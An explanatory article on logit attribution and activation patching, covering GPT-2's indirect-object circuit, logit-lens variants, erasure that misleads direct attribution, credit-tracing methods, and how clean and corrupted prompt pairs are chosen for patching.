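# Logit attribution and activation patching: the methods behind circuit analysis in language models

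## What does a reader need to know about transformers and circuits?

Logit attribution and activation patching are methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a given answer. Logit attribution measures how much each part adds directly to the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Both are standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks through the computations inside them. Researchers have used them mainly to look for circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce a particular behaviour.

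Language models are hard to understand even when their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, are public. Anyone can download the 1.6 trillion weights of the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and follow every multiplication that turns a prompt into an answer, but a complete list of weights does not show which of them matter for that answer. Developers design the training process rather than choosing the weights themselves, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a model to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled binary.

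Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should score "Mary" above "John" as the next word. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gets sentences of this kind right. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these 144 heads, if any, put "Mary" ahead. Following their work requires some knowledge of what happens to a prompt inside a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

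### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A space before a word can change how it is split. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space before it but becomes "R" and "alph" without the space. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that were each one token long, so that the words of different sentences would line up.

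For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a learned table, the embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP. Both take their input from the residual stream, after a normalisation step that brings the vector to a standard scale.

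An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes three shorter vectors from the stream at each position: the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. These weights are called the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves.

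Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, "to", which initially contains no information about Mary. Any information the model uses to predict her name must therefore reach that position through attention heads.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the layer's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed vector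 multiplied by its activation, so a single neuron can count as a component too. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analysed because they had had little success in understanding them. Wang and colleagues also concentrated on attention heads, so early work on circuits mostly describes attention.

After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation. In GPT-2, this step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, its score as a possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by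 exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### One shared vector

Every component adds its output to the same vector, and both methods depend on this fact. At the last position, leaving aside some constant terms,

final vector = embedding + sum of all attention-head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

Textbook descriptions make this sum a little hard to see, because they join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream is a sum of 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Multiplication by the unembedding matrix distributes over a sum, so each logit is also a sum of 157 parts, one from each term.

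The terms in this sum are not independent. A late head computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so changing an early term also changes later ones. The final normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides the sum by a number that depends on the whole sum. Researchers usually fix that number at its value in the run under study, which makes the step linear.

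Some recent models don't simply add each layer's output to a single residual stream. *mHC* (2025) proposes a design, used in DeepSeek-V4, that keeps several residual streams side by side. Before each layer, a set of weights combines the streams into a single input. Afterwards, other weights spread the layer's output over the streams and mix the streams with one another. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design, Attention Residuals, which gives each layer a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that the model computes afresh for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of Attention Residuals.

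Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) write in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. The problem is probably limited, because if a researcher records the mixing weights on a given prompt and holds them fixed, the final vector is still a sum of component outputs, each with a known weight. Peng and colleagues froze the weights in this way for some of their experiments. Freezing the weights leaves out any effect that a component has by changing them.

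### Logit difference

The Mary and John sentence is an example of the indirect object identification task. The opening clause introduces two names, the main clause repeats one of them as its subject, and the correct continuation is the other. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, with the two names in either order.

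Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that "Mary" is more probable than "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, and most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, since the sentence could also continue with "the barman" or "her sister".

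Probability thus depends both on whether a name comes next and on which name it is. The logit difference isolates the choice of name, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. As a result, a component that prepares the model to output some name, without favouring either, scores zero even if the model could not do the task without it. The logit difference is also the dot product of the final vector with a single direction, the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", so it splits into a sum over components just as a logit does.

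### Circuits, from images to text

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature is a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to something recognisable. One of their circuits builds curve detectors from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights between detectors of similar orientation and negative weights between detectors of opposed orientation. Another has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. In these cases the researchers could work out the mechanism almost directly from the weights.

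That approach is hard to apply to transformers, in part because a head's attention pattern changes with every prompt. Elhage and colleagues began with toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found a circuit for continuing repeated text. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a passage in which "Mr Dursley" has already occurred and the text has again reached "Mr D". The name consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the first "urs", a head in the first layer records that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, matches the current token to that record, attends to "urs" and raises its logit. The circuit consists of these two heads and the connection between them.

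By this point the nodes had changed from features to components, and Wang and colleagues made the change explicit. They treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, neurons, embeddings and other terms in the model's computation, and its edges are the interactions between those terms. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for the indirect-object task contains 26 attention heads. Defining circuits this way is convenient because the model's architecture determines the list of nodes in advance, but it assumes that heads and neurons are sensible units. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that they are, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

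### Observation, intervention and two kinds of effect

Researchers can investigate whether a component belongs to a circuit in two ways. They can observe it by recording its output or attention pattern during an ordinary run, or they can intervene by replacing its output and letting the rest of the model compute from there. Observation can show that information is present at some point in the model, but observation alone can mislead researchers about whether that information has a causal effect on the answer.

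Peng and colleagues trained a model of 781 million parameters with four parallel residual streams. A standard measure of similarity suggested that some of the streams held much the same content, but the model's output did not depend on them equally. The researchers set two streams at a time to zero and then restored one of them. With streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the output, on average across layers, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

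Logit attribution calculates each component's share of the logits from the values in one run, without intervening in the model's computation as activation patching does. It captures only a component's direct effect, which is its influence on the output straight through the residual stream while every other component's output stays fixed. Activation patching in its basic form captures the total effect, which also includes everything that later components do in response.

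A component's direct effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In the "Mr Dursley" circuit, the first-layer head writes its record at an earlier position, the first "urs". That record is not a term in the vector from which the model makes its prediction, so the head's direct effect is zero. Without the record, however, the induction head has nothing to match, and the prediction gets worse. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 small. They identified three late heads that write the correct name directly to the output, then knocked out all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Measuring only direct effects would have made the three heads seem indispensable, but a researcher might have overlooked them after seeing how little their removal changed.

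A circuit found in this way describes one behaviour in one model, usually on one family of prompts. Researchers can apply logit attribution and activation patching to other behaviours, prompts and models, provided they can read the model's internal values and, for patching, overwrite them. The methods may therefore have lasted better than the circuits found with them, but this stronger claim has to be tested against later work on larger models.

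## How does logit attribution work, and what does it miss?

Logit attribution grew out of a simpler technique, the logit lens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied a transformer's last step, normalisation and unembedding, to the residual stream after earlier layers. The stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so this always yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary, but it was unclear whether the early logits would mean anything.

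In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top-scoring tokens at intermediate layers mostly made sense. In the earliest layers they were sometimes nonsense. Later layers favoured words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the model, its final prediction usually ranked near the top. After the words "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers favoured "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The actual next word was "billion". The top-scoring tokens were almost never the input tokens.

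The lens also missed some of the information in the model. In a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers. The model had kept the information at the earlier position and moved it only at the end. nostalgebraist warned that the activations probably hold other information that logits cannot show.

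A model does not have to keep its intermediate vectors readable by the logit lens. It could rotate the residual stream at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then return meaningless predictions. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies do not hold equally well in all models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one of the paper's examples, the lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens instead learns a separate correction for each layer, because the same feature may have a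 different direction in early layers than in late ones.

### From the stream to single components

Because each layer adds to the stream, the logit lens gives a running total. Subtracting one reading from the next shows what the layer in between added, although normalisation complicates this. In 2021 nostalgebraist extended the lens to the separate contributions of attention and MLP layers. The method also works for a single head or neuron, because its output is a vector of the same length as the stream, and for the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder.

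Logit attribution applies this projection to every component that writes to the final vector. Call the final vector at the last position x, and the component outputs that make it up c₁ to cₙ. Let d be the answer direction, the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Leaving normalisation aside for the moment,

logit difference = x · d = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · d = c₁ · d + c₂ · d + … + cₙ · d

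The term cₖ · d is the contribution of component k. If it is positive, the component pushed the model towards "Mary", and if it is negative, towards "John". The calculation needs one run of the model and one dot product per component.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the answer direction is (2, −1) and the final vector is the sum of three terms. The last column includes the effect of normalisation, which here divides the vector by 0.5.

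| Component | Output | Contribution | After dividing by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Head A | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Head B | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Sum | (0.9, 0.7) | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Head A pushes strongly toward the correct answer, and head B pushes away from it. If A is in an earlier layer than B, the running total rises from 0.3 to 2.1, then falls to 1.1. The final figure alone doesn't show that the two heads had opposite effects.

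Researchers can also split a single logit instead of a difference, but then they need a baseline. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so part of a raw logit may have no bearing on the prediction. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) report that GPT-2 assigns its target words raw logits of around −100. Splitting up that number would mostly explain an offset that every word shares, so they subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target word's. In a logit difference, the offset cancels without this step.

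*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows a typical use of logit attribution. The researchers had already traced how GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym, mainly to heads 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). They then used an algorithm to generate examples that the model got wrong, which tended to be acronyms whose third letter was A or S. Logit attribution identified head 10.10 as the main source of these errors. The researchers also projected that head's output onto the directions of different capital letters to see which letters it promoted instead. The method suits this sort of question because a late head that writes a wrong letter straight into the output has a large direct effect.

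### The final normalisation

The derivation above left out the normalisation between the final vector and the unembedding. In GPT-2 it computes

normalised vector = w ⊙ (x − mean of x) / s + b

where s is the standard deviation of the entries of x (with a tiny constant added for numerical safety), w and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Most of this is harmless. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so researchers can subtract each component's own mean from it. They can fold w into the answer direction and treat b as one more constant term.

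Only the division by s breaks additivity. If every component's output doubled, x and s would both double, and the logits would not change. No fixed contribution per component can reproduce that behaviour.

Once researchers fix s at its recorded value, they divide every contribution by the same number, and the contributions again add up to the model's logit difference, apart from the constant terms. In the example, s is 0.5, so each contribution doubles and the total becomes 2.2. The choice of scale cannot change which component ranks first on a single prompt, but it does affect averages over many prompts, because prompts with a small s count for more.

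Because logit attribution holds s constant, it describes the run that took place and is less reliable for predicting what would happen without a component. Removing head A from the example leaves the vector (−0.1, 0.5), with an unscaled logit difference of −0.7. At the old scale of 0.5 this becomes −1.4, a drop of 3.6 from the original 2.2, which is exactly the amount credited to A. But a real model would recompute the scale. If the scale shrank in proportion to the length of the vector, it would fall to about 0.22, and the logit difference would be about −3.1, a drop of 5.3. The example exaggerates the problem because head A supplies most of a vector with only three terms. Removing one head among 157 terms usually changes the scale far less.

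Chen and colleagues' version of the calculation applies only to models that normalise the input to each layer, as GPT-2 does. Some older designs, including the original BERT, normalise the residual stream after every addition and need a different decomposition.

### Source tokens and weights

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution can be split further into one part per token. Suppose head A in the example puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "store", and the vectors it moves from them have dot products of 2.1 and −0.9 with the answer direction. Then "Mary" contributes 1.89 and "store" contributes −0.09, which add up to the head's total of 1.8.

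*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) applied this split to grammar. Given "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have" by a logit difference of 3.1, although the nearest noun is plural. The paper's method attributed this preference to "report", the word that determines the verb. Three standard alternatives, two based on gradients and one on deleting words from the input, did not identify "report" and disagreed with one another.

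After the first layer, the vector at the position of "report" also contains information that attention has mixed in from other positions, so its contribution can't be credited to "report" alone. Ferrando and colleagues estimated how much of each vector comes from each input word and divided the vector's contribution among the words in those proportions. In their illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The estimate is approximate because it treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below. Across several datasets, the attributions matched the grammatically relevant words better than the alternatives did, with or without this correction, and the correction helped most when the relevant word was far from the verb. These results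 are encouraging, but the comparison assumes that the model relies on the same words a grammarian would.

Splitting by source token also takes the attention pattern as given. It shows what a head moved from "Mary", but not why the head attended to "Mary".

Researchers can also compute these products from the weights alone, without a prompt. In a model with one attention layer, multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding matrix gives a table with an entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. Each entry is the amount by which attending to the first token raises the logit of the second. Elhage and colleagues used these tables to find that 10 of the 12 heads in such a model mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. They also found mistakes in what the heads promote. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep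 … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it computes where to attend separately from what to promote. Multiplying the embedding directly by the unembedding gives the contribution of the current token alone, which partly reflects common word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

Analyzing weights covers all prompts at once, but it is unwieldy because a single head's table has some 2.5 billion entries with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In deeper models, the heads read a stream that earlier layers have already added to, so a table built from the embeddings describes only part of what they do. MLP weights are even harder to analyze because a single feature typically involves most of a layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Nanda, 2024, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*). Most work on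 circuits in language models has therefore relied on activations from particular prompts.

### Direct effects only

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts the method's main limitation in one line. Write a for the output of some head, and R(a) for everything that later layers compute. Leaving out normalisation,

logits = W(a + R(a)) = Wa + WR(a)

where W is the unembedding matrix. The first term is the direct effect. Whatever the head does by changing the second term, logit attribution credits to other components.

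As a result, logit attribution can give a head too little or too much credit. A head that works entirely through later heads may get no credit, like the first-layer head in the "Mr Dursley" circuit. A head may also get full credit for output that a later head mostly cancels. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head responds to A's output by subtracting 1.5. Logit attribution assigns 2 to A and −1.5 to the later head, which correctly adds up to 0.5. But removing A's output would lower the logit difference by only 0.5, because the later head would no longer subtract 1.5.

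Suppose instead that the later head subtracts 1.5 whatever A does. The attributions are still 2 and −1.5, but A's total effect is now 2. The dot products can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the later head would have done if A's output had been different. Telling them apart requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

One reason to expect cases of the first kind is that components share limited space in the residual stream, where information stays until something removes it. Elhage and colleagues estimated that the MLP layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also reported tentative, indirect evidence that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading a vector and writing its negative. For example, some neurons have output weights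 that point nearly opposite to their input weights.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case. They studied gelu-4l, a model with four layers, eight heads in each layer and a stream of 512 entries, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To follow a component's output b through the model, they measured how much of it remained in the stream a at each later point:

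projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of b, and 0 means nothing is left in b's direction. The researchers computed this ratio for every component on 300 random samples of training text. The most striking result came from L0H2, head 2 in layer 0. Its ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

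Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output. The six heads might have written a similar vector whatever L0H2 did. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. They estimated that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depended on the six heads reading L0H2's output.

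To see how this erasure shows up in logit attribution, they took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples and calculated L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between them. They did the same for the six erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from reading L0H2. They isolated that part by comparing a normal run with one where they had set L0H2's output to zero. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, meaning that the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This is less than the 90.7% of the vector that the heads removed, because the 61% figure covers only the directions that separate likely next tokens.

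To exploit this weakness, the researchers then picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors happen to line up with L0H2's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore) and wrote a natural prompt for each. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. Logit attribution assigned a substantial share of this preference to L0H2. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, it still favoured "bottom" by almost the same amount. When they did the same to the heads with the largest contributions on each prompt, those contributions changed drastically, as expected of heads that use the context.

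Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions is a little too strong. The head does add a vector that favours "bottom", and logit attribution measures it correctly. But the replacement test shows that the vector is almost the same on every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model predicts "bottom" on this one. The erasure, a separate finding, means that even this constant contribution mostly disappears before the output.

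Because of this constancy, they recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and averaging the results. If a head always favours "bottom" over "top", it gets positive credit where "bottom" is right and negative credit where "top" is right, and the two cancel. Averaging does not help with a head whose output depends on the prompt but is still erased, so they also recommend checking with activation patching. The study covers only one head in one small model, so it leaves unclear how common such erasure is.

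### Tracing credit backwards

Logit attribution misses indirect effects, but one can try to account for them by tracing credit backwards. If a late head gets credit for the answer, one passes that credit to the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this until reaching the prompt. Chen and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called UNPACK, which needs a single run of the model and no intervention, gradients or training.

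UNPACK starts from ordinary logit attribution. It divides a head's credit among the tokens the head attended to, and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, according to how much each supplied in the direction being credited. It then passes each share back to the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's share goes to the components that wrote to the residual stream it read. A head reads the stream through its query, key and value, so UNPACK sends a third of the credit back through each. The procedure repeats, layer by layer, until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. Throughout, UNPACK holds attention patterns and neuron activations fixed at their values from the run, much as ordinary logit attribution fixes the normalisation scale.

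Some of these choices are conventions, most obviously the equal split in three. Another limits how far credit can grow when positive and negative shares almost cancel. The method's ranking of input tokens fell to chance level without this limit, but the results were stable over a wide range of settings when it was used.

Interventions largely supported the connections that underlie the method. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influences later attention heads and MLP layers, then subtracted the component's output from the input to one of those heads or layers and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They tested 56 to 156 cases in each of five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2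 small, UNPACK also recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. The expected kind of head appeared in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better among the heads feeding the relevant input.

Those ranks leave out the layer-0 heads because, when included, they received a large share of the credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task. Chen and colleagues found this by running matched controls with three different names, so that there was no repeated name to detect. The table shows how much credit four heads received for feeding a later group of heads that helps suppress the repeated name.

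| Head | Share of credit, task prompts | Share of credit, controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (detects repeated tokens) | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 (induction head) | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | 10.82% | 14.65% |

The comparison shows that the attribution of heads 0.11 and 0.1 has little to do with repeated names, although on the task prompts alone they look far more important than the two heads above them. Chen and colleagues liken layer-0 components to a bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of input. L0H2 in gelu-4l, another layer-0 head, also fits this description.

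Subtracting the control from the task can miss components that matter, though. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes head 0.1, which they found by intervention to be one of the heads that detect repeated tokens, yet its credit went up on the controls. A head can presumably receive the same amount of credit for sending different information. The model may also need a contribution that stays constant between task and control. Embeddings are present on every prompt, but in the Pythia experiments, cutting them off from the MLP layers was catastrophic at every model size.

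Attribution avoids the extra runs that patching requires, but researchers still need a second prompt for comparison to tell which contributions belong to the task. Chen and colleagues motivate their method partly by the fact that patching needs a suitable counterfactual prompt, which some prompts lack. Their results on a second task, predicting a year later than a given one, weaken that argument. They had no matched control for this task, and layer-0 components filled the top of nearly every ranking. The known circuit components ranked near 10th among all sources and rose to the top four only after the researchers removed layer 0 by hand.

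## How does activation patching work?

Researchers have to intervene in a model's computation to find out how an earlier component affects later ones. In activation patching, they take an internal value from a run on one prompt, insert it into a run on another, and let the rest of the model compute from there.

### Two origins

Part of the method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how one event affects another through intermediate steps. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which some of the drug's effect passes. To isolate that part, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it:

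indirect effect = outcome(no drug, aspirin as with drug) − outcome(no drug, aspirin as without drug)

Doctors can rarely measure a drug's effect on an individual patient, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can make this comparison in a language model, because they can run the same prompt repeatedly and set any internal value by hand.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, using an edit to the prompt as the treatment and neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the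 neuron to the value it had with "man".

They did the same for the attention patterns of heads, using another set of sentences. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 still mattered, because they reduced the effect.

In Pearl's terms, these experiments measure the edited word's indirect effect on the output through the component. If we treat the component as the cause instead, the same quantity is its total effect.

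The other origin of activation patching is the interchange intervention, which tests a hypothesis about what an internal value represents. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Negation reverses the direction of implication, so "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". An algorithm for such cases could determine how the two words are related, then reverse the relation if the sentence contains "not". If a vector in BERT represents the relation, replacing it with the corresponding vector from an example with the opposite relation should flip the answer.

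The researchers swapped the vector at one promising location between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. They found four groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. Groups this large would almost never occur by chance, but the largest had only 98 examples, under 4% of the dataset. The result therefore supports the algorithm for some examples but doesn't explain most of the dataset.

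In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the logic with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one location holds the sum of the first two. If so, running the network on (1, 2, 3) while replacing that location's value with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis. This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes, because the output must match a specific prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops such tests into a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

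### Rival names

Because the method has several origins, it also has several names.

| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replacing an internal value with one from another run, in either direction |
| Interchange intervention | The same operation, usually as a test of what the value represents |
| Causal mediation analysis | The statistical framework, and sometimes the operation itself |
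| Causal tracing | Copying clean values into a corrupted run, often one corrupted with random noise |
| Resample ablation | Copying values from a different prompt into a clean run |

Papers use different terms for activation patching and for the runs it involves. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms for activation patching, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against "causal tracing" because it has both a broad and a narrow meaning. They call the run that supplies the value the "source" and the run that receives it the "destination". Work on interchange interventions, such as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), calls the receiving input the "base".

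### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
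3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The researcher then compares the three outputs, usually by their logit differences:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Take the Mary and John sentence as the clean prompt, and replace the second "John" with "Mary" to make the corrupted one. The correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The logit difference is still logit("Mary") − logit("John") in every run. If it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching some head, then

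score = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Scores can fall outside this range. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards the corrupted answer.

The scores of different components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a head is responsible for three quarters of the effect. If one head acts entirely through another, patching the earlier head also restores the later one, and both can score 0.75. In logit attribution, by contrast, the contributions add up to the logit difference. A score of 0.5 also needs careful interpretation, because in this example a patch that merely erased the model's preference between the two names would give a logit difference of 0 and therefore that score.

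To search for a circuit, researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest. Patching every head of GPT-2 small individually takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. In larger models, the compute required becomes a serious problem, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, before moving to single heads, MLP layers or neurons. Patching the stream one position at a time shows where in the prompt the model holds the relevant information at each layer. Patching every position at once at a given layer would not show this, because all later layers would then compute what they did in the clean run and the score would always be exactly 1.

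### Choosing the pair of prompts

An activation contains information about many things at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations may reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Removing a component can damage any of these. With patching, the researcher chooses which one to change, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with three different partners for this prompt:

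- "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark. Patching between the two prompts locates components that handle the landmark or recall its location.
- "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language. Patching locates components that represent the language, while the model may use the same machinery to recall the fact.
- Ending the prompt with "in the city of" or "in the country of" changes which fact the model should recall about the same landmark.

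A matched pair isolates a property because a patch can only transfer differences. If a component gives the same output on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", swapping the outputs changes nothing, and the component scores 0. A component that only detects that the text is English would score 0, even if the model could not answer without it. A low score therefore means only that a component did not transmit this particular difference, not that it is unimportant.

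We can corrupt the Mary and John sentence in many ways, depending on which names we change and where. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean sentence "Mary and John … John", whose answer is "Mary". It also includes a position-only change that Wang and colleagues used.

| Corrupted sentence | Correct answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | The names, but not their positions |
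| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | The answer's position, but not the name |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

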